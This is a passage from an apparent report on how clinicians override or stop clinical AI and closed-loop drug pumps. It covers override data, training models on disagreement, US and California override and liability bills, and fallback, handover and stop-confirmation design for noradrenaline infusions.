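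Clinicians sometimes override an alert without disagreeing with it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of an alert about high blood pressure in kidney disease, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (60 per cent). In 88 per cent of those overrides, they gave as their reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A nurse should repeat the measurement in the lowered-bed case, but a crude count of overrides would include that as a refusal.

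Override rates also depend on the mix of patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might make a painkiller riskier. Emergency clinicians overrode 4 per cent and rheumatologists 57 per cent. Patients' earlier use of these drugs may explain the gap. Across all specialties, clinicians overrode 60 per cent of alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before and 4 per cent for the rest, and rheumatologists probably see more people who have taken them for years.

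The rejection rate for AI suggestions can miss most of the corrections clinicians make. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, physicians rejected only 7 of 400 language-model suggestions (1.75 per cent) but modified another 24 per cent. For suggestions about medication, they modified 62 per cent. Acceptance rates also vary between users of the same system. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists accepted 68, 66 and 41 per cent of the AI's suggestions, but those rates alone cannot show which radiologist had the best judgement.

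Acceptance can also mean more than one thing, though each would appear as the same click in a log. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of clinicians making treatment decisions with AI information, separates confirmation, in which the clinician already had the same plan, from acceptance, in which the clinician had no plan and adopted the system's.

### What to record instead

To interpret an override, a hospital needs to know what was on the screen (including the proposed dose and the data behind it), who saw it, how long they had it open, what they did instead and what then happened to the patient. An entry with only "Recommendation rejected" would omit everything that explains the refusal. For the lowered bed, a useful entry would show that the system proposed 8 on a pressure of 61, that the bedside nurse refused after 20 seconds and kept the rate at 6, and that the pressure read 69 once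 the nurse had moved the sensor.

US certification rules for health records require exportable feedback data that include the intervention, the action taken, any user comment, the user's identity, the date and the location (*Decision support interventions*, 2025). The minimum list does not include viewing time or the patient's outcome.

A signature after two seconds may reflect an expert's speed rather than routine assent. In Yi, Chae and colleagues' *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians took a median of three seconds per image both with and without AI. Planted errors measure vigilance more directly. Detailed logs also identify individuals, and staff who expect managers to use the records against them may stop overriding.

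### Training a model on overrides

A company could also use these records to improve its AI system. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes using each response to a recommendation to teach the system which action is better. Developers already train chatbots in a similar way, using people's choices between two answers.

The clinician can accept, modify or reject the recommendation. A modification carries the most information. If the system proposes 8 and the clinician enters 7, the model learns that 7 was better and that 8 was slightly too high. A rejection with no recorded alternative shows only that something was wrong.

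The method estimates a value R for each action, given the patient and the organisation. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative a to the recommendation r is

P(a preferred to r) = σ(β × [R(a) − R(r)]), with β = β₀ + β₁κ.

The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives one half when the two actions have equal value. The term κ is the clinician's estimated capability in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1. Training adjusts R until it predicts clinicians' choices, and β gives the choices of capable clinicians more weight.

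Singh and colleagues include capability to guard against what they call suppression bias. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians override a recommendation to start a heart failure drug because they have never started one and would rather refer the patient to a cardiologist. A simple model counts these overrides as evidence against the recommendation and stops making it. If those 35 instead have a capability of 0.2 and the 15 who accept have a capability of 0.9, the result depends on β₀ and β₁. With β₀ = 0.2 and β₁ = 0.8, the overrides have a total weight of 12.6 and the acceptances 13.8, so the model keeps the recommendation. With β₀ = 0.4 and β₁ = 0.6, the totals are 18.2 and 14.1, and the model drops it. These weights are invented, but they show that a setting no clinician sees can determine whether a recommendation is kept.

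The method's estimate of capability is also a problem because it depends partly on how well the current model predicts a clinician's choices. A clinician who often disagrees with the model, perhaps rightly, therefore loses influence over it. The paper acknowledges this circularity and proposes checking the trained model against patients' outcomes. It also warns that if the most capable clinicians share a bad habit, the weighting will amplify it. The proposal comes from work on a single platform for chronic disease, and the team has not yet reported whether its predictions hold.

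In a study by Yi and colleagues, 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images, then did so again three months later with an AI's answers available. Where their first diagnosis had differed from the AI's, they rejected its answer 104 times, and their final diagnosis was right in only 31.7 per cent of those cases. A model trained to copy these rejections would learn a wrong answer about two times in three. The AI was 95 per cent accurate on these images, so most disagreements were bound to be clinicians' mistakes, and rejections of a less accurate system would be right more often.

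Singh and colleagues also sort overrides by cause. The clinician may know something missing from the data, may judge the same facts differently, or may lack the time or skill to follow the advice, or a local protocol may forbid following it. Only a different judgement of the same facts is direct evidence against the recommendation. A nurse who refuses a rate of 8 because someone lowered the bed knows something missing from the data, so the remedy is to give the system the sensor's height rather than train it to propose lower doses. But clinicians don't label their reasons this way, so the software has to infer them from patterns of behaviour.

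Outcomes may not correct a wrong guess, because they may be measured by the same misplaced sensor that led to the bad proposal. If nobody moves the sensor, the pressure still reads 61 after the nurse refuses, and someone reading the log could conclude that refusing left the patient with low pressure. If the nurse had accepted, the reading might have risen to 70 and looked like a success, while the true pressure was 78.

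Once a model stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so the records contain no evidence that it was right. Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally bringing back dropped recommendations to test them against held-out cases, and comparing the model's advice with clinical guidelines. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* calls for particular scrutiny of systems that keep learning after deployment, because their performance can drift and their biases can grow, and for someone to be responsible for each update. For the noradrenaline system, that would mean testing a retrained model before it controls a pump, in case it has learned to set doses according to one unit's night-shift habits.

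## Who may stop the system, and what protects them

A nurse may recognise in time that an infusion rate is wrong and still let it through, for example because hospital policy leaves the decision to a doctor, or because the last colleague who refused the system's dose had to explain herself to a manager. Freedom to act therefore requires both permission to intervene and protection from punishment for doing so. A hospital can give permission in its own policies, but protection also depends on employment and liability law, which legislators have only begun to adapt to clinical AI.

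### What makes a person qualified

"Qualified" can mean that someone holds a professional licence, has trained on this system, or is responsible for this patient. A specialist visiting from another hospital has the licence but may never have used the pump. The nurse at the next bed knows how to use the pump but doesn't know that the doctors changed this patient's target pressure an hour ago. A person with diabetes who wears an insulin pump has no licence, yet may know the device and their own condition better than anyone else.

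Recent US legislation relies mainly on the licence. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces a California law on clinical decision support that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) contains the final text of a companion bill that he vetoed the same day. Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), S. 2997, on 9 October 2025.

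| Measure | Licence | Training on the system | Responsibility for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 (signed) | Licence or certificate required | Not mentioned | Applies to professionals' care of a patient |
| AB 2575 (vetoed) | Decision must be within the worker's scope of practice | Not mentioned | Worker must provide direct patient care |
| Right to Override Act (bill) | Licence, registration or certificate, with some exemptions | Employer must provide it | Not required |

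The federal definition is the widest. It includes home health aides, doctors who admit patients to a hospital that doesn't employ them, and insurance staff who decide whether a plan will cover a treatment. It also requires employers to provide training, but doesn't make training a condition of the right to override. That is sensible, because otherwise a hospital could take the right away by not training anyone.

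Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to carry it out. This complements Article 14, which requires the maker to supply the means to override or stop the system, because a night nurse with a stop button also needs permission to press it. But the EU has postponed the rules for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028. Until then, the Act would not require a European hospital that installed the noradrenaline system to assign anyone to oversee it.

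### Why more people should be able to stop the system than restart it

Suppose letting a wrong rate through does 20 times as much harm as needlessly switching off automatic adjustment. Switching it off is worthwhile if the chance that the rate is wrong exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. By the same reasoning, nobody should switch it back on until the chance that the fault remains is below 5 per cent.

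The threshold is the same for stopping and restarting the system, but it is much easier to have a 5 per cent suspicion that something is wrong than to be 95 per cent sure that all is well. A healthcare assistant who has just lowered the bed may know nothing about noradrenaline, but knowing that the bed has moved is reason enough to stop the system. Restarting it takes someone who can check the sensor's height, compare its reading with an arm cuff's and judge whether the current rate suits the patient.

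Other people are also more likely to notice a mistaken stop than a mistaken restart. After a stop, the screen shows that automatic control is off and a nurse has to adjust the pump by hand, whereas after a mistaken restart everything looks normal.

The argument depends on what the stop does. If the button halts a noradrenaline pump, the patient's blood pressure can collapse within minutes, so a needless stop may do as much harm as a wrong rate. If the two harms are equal, the probability of error that justifies a stop rises from 5 to 50 per cent, and a vague suspicion is no longer enough. For a similar reason, the maker of the LifeVest defibrillator tells relatives never to press the buttons that hold off a shock.

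A hospital using the noradrenaline system should therefore give two separate permissions. Anyone caring for the patient could switch off automatic adjustment, which would leave the drug running at a steady rate and call a nurse, because the rate would no longer change if the patient got sicker. Only someone able to treat a fall in blood pressure could stop the drug.

If a nurse needs a doctor's permission to stop the system, the veto may come too late. In the earlier example, the system waited 60 seconds before acting, staff took 40 seconds on average to respond, and 22 per cent of needed vetoes came too late. If the nurse must then spend 30 seconds getting a doctor's permission by phone, 47 per cent come too late, and if the call takes a minute or more, they all do. The problem doesn't arise when the system acts only after approval, because the nurse can leave the proposal unanswered while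 phoning. A restart can also wait for the doctor if someone can adjust the pump by hand in the meantime.

### The federal bill

The *Right to Override Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would require employers that use clinical decision support to let health professionals override an output "in a timely manner" when, in their own judgement at the time, the override is appropriate for the patient. An employer could not punish a nurse for such an override, even if the system later turned out to have been right.

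Punishment under the bill includes dismissal, a worse schedule, a poor performance review and the loss of admitting privileges. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation and up to $769,870 for a repeated one. The professional could also sue, and a court could order the employer to take a dismissed nurse back while the case was pending. Each employer would need a committee on these systems that meets at least every three months and has at least as many non-managers as managers.

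Employers would also have to prohibit the sharing of override records that identify a professional. Health workers have some reason to worry about such data. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes a woman who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente and says that, because of her hoarse voice, she struggles with software that scores her empathy. But a hospital needs a nurse's records to check whether she approves every proposal. The bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether her manager could see them. The ban also has an exception for malpractice cases, so a record that her manager could not circulate might still be used as evidence against her in court.

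The bill's wording suits advisory systems better than systems that act on their own. It covers technology that "supports decision-making" and defines an override as a decision contrary to an output. A doctor who enters 5 millilitres an hour when the system proposes 8 clearly meets that definition. It is less clear whether the bill would protect a nurse who switches off a pump controller that makes its own decisions, although the bill's definition of an output includes a "decision".

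The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's two bills

California's AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when software informs a patient's care. Like most of the state's laws signed in 2026, it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

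The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* describes a stricter earlier version of the bill, which required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output and that professionals actually exercised independent judgement. Under the final law, a doctor who signs every proposal after two seconds still has the ability to judge, so the hospital has arguably complied. The California Hospital Association had opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, and its *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* lists the association as neutral on the amended version.

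Assemblymember Mia Bonta, who wrote the law, supports it with evidence that clinicians' ability to judge AI outputs may achieve little. Her statement in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of AB 1979 cites the experiment by Jabbour's team in which a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even though they were free to reject its predictions.

The law's prohibitions may matter more. A facility may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. A hospital therefore can't replace the nurse with an unlicensed assistant who enters whatever rate the software displays. The law may also prohibit letting the noradrenaline system change the rate by itself, depending on whether adjusting a dose within limits set by a doctor counts as a reserved function.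 A Californian clinic would probably break the law if it copied the last phase of Utah's renewal pilot, in which most prescriptions are issued without a doctor's review.

AB 1979 does not specifically ban punishing a professional who overrides the software. A nurse could argue that a hospital that disciplines people for overriding has not taken reasonable steps to preserve their judgement, but no court has yet had the chance to consider this.

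AB 2575 would have prohibited employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" overriding the software or relying on it. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's procedures, except any that required them to defer to the software. Without that exception, a hospital could have adopted a policy against overriding the software and punished workers for violating it.

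LegiScan's *CA AB2575* records that the Senate refused to pass the bill on 28 August 2026, with 18 votes in favour, 10 against and 12 senators not voting, but agreed to reconsider it. Both houses approved an amended version three days later.

The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* of AB 2575 includes a statement by the bill's author, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, that employers press health workers to defer to AI systems and that workers face blame when the advice fails. Another supporter, California Nurses Association president Sandy Reding, called nurses "the last line of defense" in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* and accused employers of wanting machines to overrule them.

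A coalition of hospitals, insurers and doctors' groups replied that the bill would protect bad decisions as well as good ones. California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the coalition's letter to the Senate, argued that workers could override potentially life-saving advice without review, and that a hospital could face liability for correcting a clinician's error through peer review or discipline. California Hospital Association's *AI Issue Marks Final Push of Legislative Session* warned of "a protected class of health care workers". Neither the union's press release nor the coalition's letter gives a figure for how often employers punish overrides or how often overrides harm patients.

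The hospitals overstated their case in the letter, because the bill left employers free to act against a worker who gave substandard care. But in a closed loop, it is hard to separate substandard care from refusing the system's proposals. For example, a nurse might refuse eight correct increases in a row while the patient's pressure stays dangerously low for an hour. The hospital could discipline the nurse for failing to treat the low pressure but not for refusing the proposals, although the nurse failed to treat it by refusing them.

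Newsom vetoed the bill over a similar difficulty. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the Labor Commissioner, the state official who handles workplace complaints, would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. The final text was meant to avoid this by stating that the Commissioner need not decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. Yet if a hospital claimed that it had disciplined a nurse for poor care, the Commissioner could hardly judge whether that was the real reason without looking at the care. Having a panel with clinical members advise on such cases seems better than having no specific protection.

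Newsom also vetoed SB 903, which would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. He considered the bill's restrictions too broad, including its requirement for direct approval of routine screening results. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, told Johnson that the state still had work to do on AI in health care and human oversight. Unions had won seven of the nine AI bills they pushed for, but both vetoed bills concerned health workers.

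### Blame for following and blame for refusing

A clinician may be blamed for following a wrong output or for refusing a right one. In California, the legal test is what other reasonably careful doctors would have done in similar circumstances. As more doctors rely on a system, refusing its output may become harder to defend, even if the doctor's reasons are as good as before.

The record can also make accepting a recommendation look more defensible than refusing it. If a nurse correctly refuses an increase because the sensor is in the wrong place, and the patient later has a kidney injury, the refusal looks negligent unless someone wrote down the reason. If the nurse had accepted the increase and the patient had bled, the log would show only a standard response to a low reading.

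Companies that sell these systems have a reason to hold the clinician responsible, because a clinician's right to override can protect the company from liability whether or not the clinician had a realistic chance to use it. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

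California law already prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have barred the argument that a health worker's failure to override the output was a "superseding cause". A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm, which ends the defendant's liability.

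Suppose a patient is injured because the noradrenaline system proposed a wrong rate and a nurse approved it. Under AB 2575, the developer could have argued that the nurse was partly at fault, and a jury might have assigned 30 per cent of the blame to the nurse and the rest to the developer and the hospital. Without the bill, the developer owes nothing if the nurse's approval is a superseding cause. The bill would have prevented the developer from using that approval to escape liability entirely, though the nurse could still have faced a malpractice claim.

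Because Newsom vetoed the bill, developers in California can still try this argument. His veto message did not discuss that part of the bill, according to Nonalgorithmic, so his view of it is unknown. Courts may reject the argument, because the experiments on people accepting wrong AI outputs make it hard to call a missed error unforeseeable.

### A liability shield for doctors

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants to hold manufacturers and vendors responsible, along with hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

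In one of the AMA's examples, which resembles the lowered bed, an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor has no way to verify the inputs. One criterion in FDA's guidance on decision support is that a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation, but such a review does not always help. The doctor at the workstation can see the whole basis for the proposed increase and still cannot tell that the pressure reading is false. It seems unfair to hold that doctor responsible for the sensor's error.

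The shield, as described, protects doctors who follow the system but offers no obvious protection to those who refuse it. If a doctor is 90 per cent sure that a proposed dose is wrong, following it carries no legal risk if the shield applies, while refusing it carries a 10 per cent chance of having rejected a correct dose without protection. Most doctors would still refuse, for the patient's sake. But if the doctor thinks there is only a 20 or 30 per cent chance that the dose is wrong, the law would encourage them to accept it, even though refusing may still be safer for the patient.

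| Proposal | Clinician followed a wrong output | Clinician refused a right output |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act | No specific protection | Protection from the employer |
| AB 2575 | Protection from the employer, if reliance was the only reason for punishment | The same, if the override was the only reason |
| AMA's liability shield | Protection from lawsuits, if the doctor used the product as intended | No protection described |

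Of the three, only AB 2575 treated following an AI output and refusing it alike. The federal bill favours refusal, which may help counter automation bias but leaves a nurse unprotected if she follows a system that her employer told her to use. A liability shield could avoid favouring acceptance if it also covered doctors who refused an output for a reason they recorded at the time. Patients could still claim against the developer or the hospital, and doctors would have a reason to write down what they had noticed at the bedside.

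The shield would also depend heavily on what "as intended" means. If a manufacturer's instructions tell the doctor to verify every output independently, a doctor who approves 288 proposals in a shift has almost certainly not used the product as intended, and would lose protection when it was most needed. Legislators could prevent this by writing the law to disregard instructions that nobody could follow at the system's pace.

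Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring the systems' performance, because faults in opaque software are hard for a hospital to find. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding companies responsible for what their AI systems do, but that responsibility varies by case.

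Blame for the misplaced sensor could reasonably fall on the hospital if staff had no procedure for checking the sensor after moving a bed, or on the manufacturer if the system could have compared the reading with an arm cuff but did not. It would be fair to blame the nurse only if she had the information, time and permission to stop the increase.

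## Stopping a treatment that is already running

A nurse who is allowed to stop the noradrenaline system still needs to know what stopping it will do to the patient. The pump could halt, continue at its present rate, or return to an earlier one. Halting is the most dangerous of the three for this drug.

### Safe states for four treatments

The safe state for an opioid infusion that relieves pain after surgery is no delivery. Too much opioid can stop a patient's breathing, while a pause only lets the pain return. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) models a pump that lets patients give themselves extra doses, and requires it to deliver nothing after a power failure, because a pump without power cannot monitor the dose.

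An opioid pump may still deliver a little of the drug after someone stops it. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus* (2024) describes a similar pump that responds to certain alarms by dropping to its smallest flow, which is just enough to keep the needle from clotting but still contains the drug. Someone also has to watch the patient's breathing until the opioid already in the body wears off.

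With noradrenaline, the patient's blood pressure depends on what the pump delivers in the next few minutes. The safe state is therefore for the pump to keep running at the last approved rate until somebody takes over.

Some ventilators adjust their own settings, for example by giving more oxygen when the patient's blood oxygen falls. A doctor who distrusts those adjustments wants to stop them without stopping the breaths. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* distinguishes control of a variable in the machine, such as keeping inspired oxygen at the level a clinician chose, from control of a variable in the patient, such as blood oxygen. A stop should end control of the patient variable, while the ventilator keeps control of its own variables at fixed backup settings.

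The safe state for a radiotherapy beam is off, because the radiation ends at once and the hospital can usually give the rest of the session later, whereas an overdose is irreversible. Switching off also needs very little equipment. *Auricular vagus nerve stimulator for closed-loop biofeedback-based operation* describes a device that stimulates a nerve in the ear and cuts its own stimulation power if the voltage or current exceeds a limit. The cut-off does not involve the device's processor, so it should work even if the software has crashed. This protection would not suit a noradrenaline pump, because cutting the power stops the infusion, which is the state to avoid.

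| Treatment | If delivery simply stops | Safe state | Equipment that must keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid infusion | Pain returns | No delivery | None |
| Noradrenaline infusion | Blood pressure may collapse | Last approved rate | Pump and its power supply |
| Ventilator adjustment | Patient may get no breaths | Fixed backup settings | Ventilator and its internal controls |
| Radiotherapy beam | Session is incomplete | Beam off | None |

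According to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*, all existing closed-loop insulin systems respond to a failure by returning to the background rate the user has programmed. If that rate is wrong, the patient's glucose may stay too low or too high for as long as the system uses it.

### What FDA's guidance covers

FDA's 2023 guidance covers closed-loop devices, including some anaesthesia machines and ventilators, insulin systems, devices that warm or cool patients, and systems that adjust blood-pressure drugs. It covers the noradrenaline system if the system changes the rate itself. It probably doesn't cover a version that needs a signature for every change, or an ordinary radiotherapy machine, which controls its beam rather than the patient's physiology.

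The guidance advises manufacturers preparing to apply to sell a device, and they may take another approach if it satisfies the law. It gives no specific recommendations on machine learning, but it asks manufacturers who use a learned controller to describe the model, how they trained it and whether the patients in the data resemble those who will use the device.

FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for closed-loop controllers in medical equipment, for much of the detail. The standard's scope expressly includes neural networks (IEC 2020, consolidated text). A company that claims to meet the standard therefore can't exempt its controller from the fallback requirements just because the controller learned its behaviour from data.

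Some automatic stops fall outside the standard. An amendment, IEC (2020), gives the example of equipment that stops an opioid infusion when the patient's blood oxygen falls too low. Such equipment is a closed-loop controller only if it also restarts the infusion. A stop-only interlock suits opioids because stopping is the safe direction. Noradrenaline has no safe direction, since either raising or lowering the rate can injure the patient.

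### Fallback and handover

FDA uses the standard's definition of fallback mode, which is the mode a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. In FDA's example, a sensor comes loose, and the device alerts the user and keeps delivering the drug at a predetermined level. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (2025), which applies the guidance and the standard to devices that stimulate nerves, also allows a fallback that switches the treatment off or returns it to manual control. The standard requires an alarm system where a fallback is necessary, according to Johner Institute's *closed loop systems*, a consultancy's summary of the rules.

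FDA recommends that nothing impede the user from safely taking over while a device is in fallback mode. On the noradrenaline pump, this would mean that the keypad accepts a new rate immediately, without requiring the user to enter a password or clear an alarm first. The software must also disconnect from the network so that the pump does not have two controllers.

The design should also allow for the user's reaction time. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, report that clinicians adjusting vasopressors by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond to low blood pressure. Suppose they take two minutes on average to respond to a fallback alarm, with the same exponential distribution as in the veto-window example. Then e^(−5/2), or about 8 per cent, of responses take longer than five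 minutes. A fallback that is safe for only two minutes would often stop being safe before anyone responded.

Felippe and colleagues point out that studies of blood-pressure controllers often describe the delay in taking over without measuring it, so manufacturers can't look up the right figure. A poster by MD PnP (2023), a medical-device research programme at Massachusetts General Hospital, adapts the levels of automation used for self-driving cars. At one level, the system manages part of the patient's care and watches for problems, but the clinician must be ready to take back control on request. A nurse looking after two patients may not be able to guarantee that.

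When a device enters fallback mode, FDA wants the screen to show why the mode changed, how much drug the patient received under automatic control, the vital-sign history and how to resolve the problem. IEC's amendment requires a display of the current target, the controller's output, the measured variable and any other patient measurement the controller uses. It also requires a means of logging those values.

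At a handover, the history can matter more than the current values. FDA warns that a controller can keep a measurement steady while the patient deteriorates, so the alarm that would have alerted staff never sounds. For example, a pressure of 70 is much less reassuring if the pump had to go from 4 to 7 millilitres an hour overnight to keep it there.

A device can also warn staff before it has to give up control, so that they can start reacting while automatic control is still running. FDA suggests a warning when, for instance, the pump has been at its maximum rate for longer than expected and the patient has not reached the target. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* recommends a similar warning for automated fluid delivery, comparing it to an autopilot that alerts the pilot to take over.

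### When a person stops a device that has found no fault

In the lowered-bed case, the device would not enter fallback mode, because the sensor is connected, the signal is plausible and the pump is following its commands. Felippe and colleagues consider levelling errors usually detectable through checks on the pressure waveform and standard procedures for managing the line. But a sensor at the wrong height shifts the whole waveform up or down without changing its shape, so staff would have to catch this error mainly through the procedures.

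The device may also detect no fault when a learned controller responds wrongly to an unusual patient. FDA recommends training users to leave automatic mode when the treatment doesn't look right, but most of its advice on fallback concerns faults and disturbances that the device can detect. A stop ordered by a person has several requirements that a stop triggered by a fault does not.

Staff need a stop control that they can reach and that works in every mode. The device must stop when they use it, even if its own checks have found nothing wrong. A message such as "Signal quality good. Stop anyway?" would pressure the nurse to accept the reading she distrusts.

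The safe state also must not depend on the data in doubt. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control and System Identification for a Dual-hormone Artificial Pancreas* (2022) describes a research system for diabetes. If the software cannot calculate a dose, the system gives no insulin when glucose is at or below 8.0 millimoles per litre, and only the background rate when glucose is higher. Below 4.5, it gives a small dose of glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. This fallback is sensible when a calculation fails, but if the sensor reads 10 when the true value is 4, the same rule keeps the insulin running and withholds the glucagon. A user who stopped the system because they felt shaky would need a fallback that ignored the sensor.

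A device can display the reason for a stop caused by a fault, but only the nurse knows the reason for a veto. The screen should therefore prompt for the reason once the stop has taken effect, and keep it visible to the next person. Otherwise a doctor who finds automatic control switched off and every indicator green may switch it back on.

A nurse's stop and a device's fallback after a failure also need different rules for ending. In *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, the fallback lasts until a log shows that the failure is over and the conditions for starting automatic control are met. If the same rule applied to a nurse's stop, the device could resume automatic control immediately, because it had recorded no failure.

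Finally, a fault-triggered stop can work without any message. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a design by Kim and colleagues in which a supervising computer sends each device a sequence of modes for the coming rounds. If no new commands arrive, the device works through the sequence and ends in a fail-safe mode. But if a nurse sends a stop from a workstation and the message is lost, a pump that is still receiving its usual commands will carry on as before.

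### Handing over the infusion

Suppose the hospital lets the noradrenaline system make small changes by itself but requires approval for large ones. At 02:00 someone lowers the bed, and the blood pressure reading falls from 69 to 61. The system proposes raising the rate from 6 to 8 millilitres an hour. At 02:01 the doctor at the workstation approves the change and the pump speeds up. At 02:02 the bedside nurse notices that the sensor is hanging too high and stops automatic control.

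The software stops sending rates and hands control to the keypad. The pump holds the last approved rate, 8. The screen shows that automatic control is off, that the nurse stopped it at 02:02, and that the rate went from 6 to 8 at 02:01. It also shows that the patient has received about 24 millilitres since automatic control began at 22:00, and plots the pressure over those four hours, including the sudden fall at 02:00.

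At 02:03 the nurse moves the sensor to the right height. The reading returns to 69, almost exactly on target, and a rate of 8 looks correct. Most of the effect of the extra drug is still to come, because a change in a noradrenaline infusion takes 3 to 5 minutes to affect the pressure, according to Felippe and colleagues. That is somewhat longer than the minute or two assumed for the veto window. By about 02:06 the true pressure could be 78, and the nurse may have left to see another patient.

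The stop has made matters worse in one respect, because it holds the pump at the wrong rate until a person corrects it. With the sensor back in place, the automatic system would have detected the pressure rise to 78 and turned the pump down.

The screen can prevent this if it shows the effect still to come from treatment already given. FDA suggests that manufacturers consider limits on the total amount delivered, including the part to which the body has not yet responded. The same idea would be useful at a handover, where the screen could show "Raised from 6 to 8 at 02:01, full effect expected by 02:06" next to a button that returns the pump to 6.

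Having the pump return to the earlier rate by itself would be right in this case, but it could be dangerous in a system that makes all its changes without approval. Suppose a doctor approved a rate of 4 millilitres an hour at 22:00, the patient got sicker, and the system correctly raised the rate to 7 by 02:00. The lowered bed then led the system to raise the rate to 9. If each millilitre an hour changes the pressure by 4.5 mmHg, as in the rise from 69 to 78, the possible responses to a stop compare as follows.

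| Pump's response to the stop | Rate (ml an hour) | True pressure a few minutes later (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the current rate | 9 | 78 |
| Undo the latest change | 7 | 69 |
| Return to the last rate a person approved | 4 | 56 |

Undoing the latest change gives the best result here only because the whole error came in one step. If the system had gone from 7 to 9 in four equal steps, undoing the last one would leave the pressure at about 76. If the nurse had stopped the system because it was responding too slowly to a real fall in pressure, undoing an increase would be wrong.

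The pump cannot distinguish these situations, so for a fully automatic system the better default is to hold the current rate and let the nurse choose an earlier one with a single press. For this patient, a pressure 8 mmHg above the target for a few minutes is probably less dangerous than one 14 mmHg below it. The problem is smaller if the system needs approval to move more than 1 millilitre an hour from the last approved rate, because the current and approved rates then lead to pressures less than 5 mmHg apart. In either design, the right rate changes with the patient's condition, so the pump should sound an alarm if nobody confirms the held rate within, say, five minutes.

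## Confirming that the stop took effect

In the handover at 02:02, the nurse stood beside the pump and could see what it did. Suppose instead that she phones the doctor, who presses stop at the workstation down the corridor, and the word "Stopped" appears on the screen. It could mean that the doctor requested a stop, that the workstation sent the message, that the pump received it, or that drug delivery physically changed. Only the last protects the patient, but the software can display the word as soon as the doctor requests the stop.

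### From request to physical effect

Even when every part works, these events happen at different times. In *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS*, Mangharam and Pappas give worst-case delays for a system that stops an opioid infusion when the patient's blood oxygen falls. The oxygen sensor takes up to 1 second, the network 0.5, the supervising computer 0.2 and the pump 0.1. Stopping delivery may take another 2 seconds, and the patient may take 10 more to respond. The total is 13.8 seconds, and for up to 2 of those seconds the pump has received the command but is still delivering the drug. These delays are assumptions for a model, and a busy hospital network could be slower.

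A reply of "rate set to 0" from the pump shows only that its software has accepted the command. Confirming that delivery has stopped requires measuring the motor, the fluid or the patient. FDA advises that some closed-loop devices may need to monitor the actuator to detect its faults.

No single measurement is both quick and conclusive. A sensor on the motor responds at once, but the motor can turn against a blocked tube while no drug reaches the patient, and a badly seated syringe can drain by gravity after the motor has stopped. Counting drops measures the fluid directly, but a millilitre makes only about 20 drops. That is two drops a minute at 6 millilitres an hour and just under three at 8, so telling the two rates apart takes several minutes. The patient's blood pressure takes 3 to 5 minutes to respond and changes for many other reasons. The screen could report the motor's speed first,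 then warn staff if a slower measurement does not match it.

When a doctor successfully stops automatic control of noradrenaline, the drug keeps running at a fixed rate. The doctor needs to see that automatic control is off and that the measured delivery rate matches the rate the pump is supposed to hold. The label "Stopped" would be dangerous even if accurate, because a colleague might think the patient was receiving no drug.

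### How a stop can fail on the way

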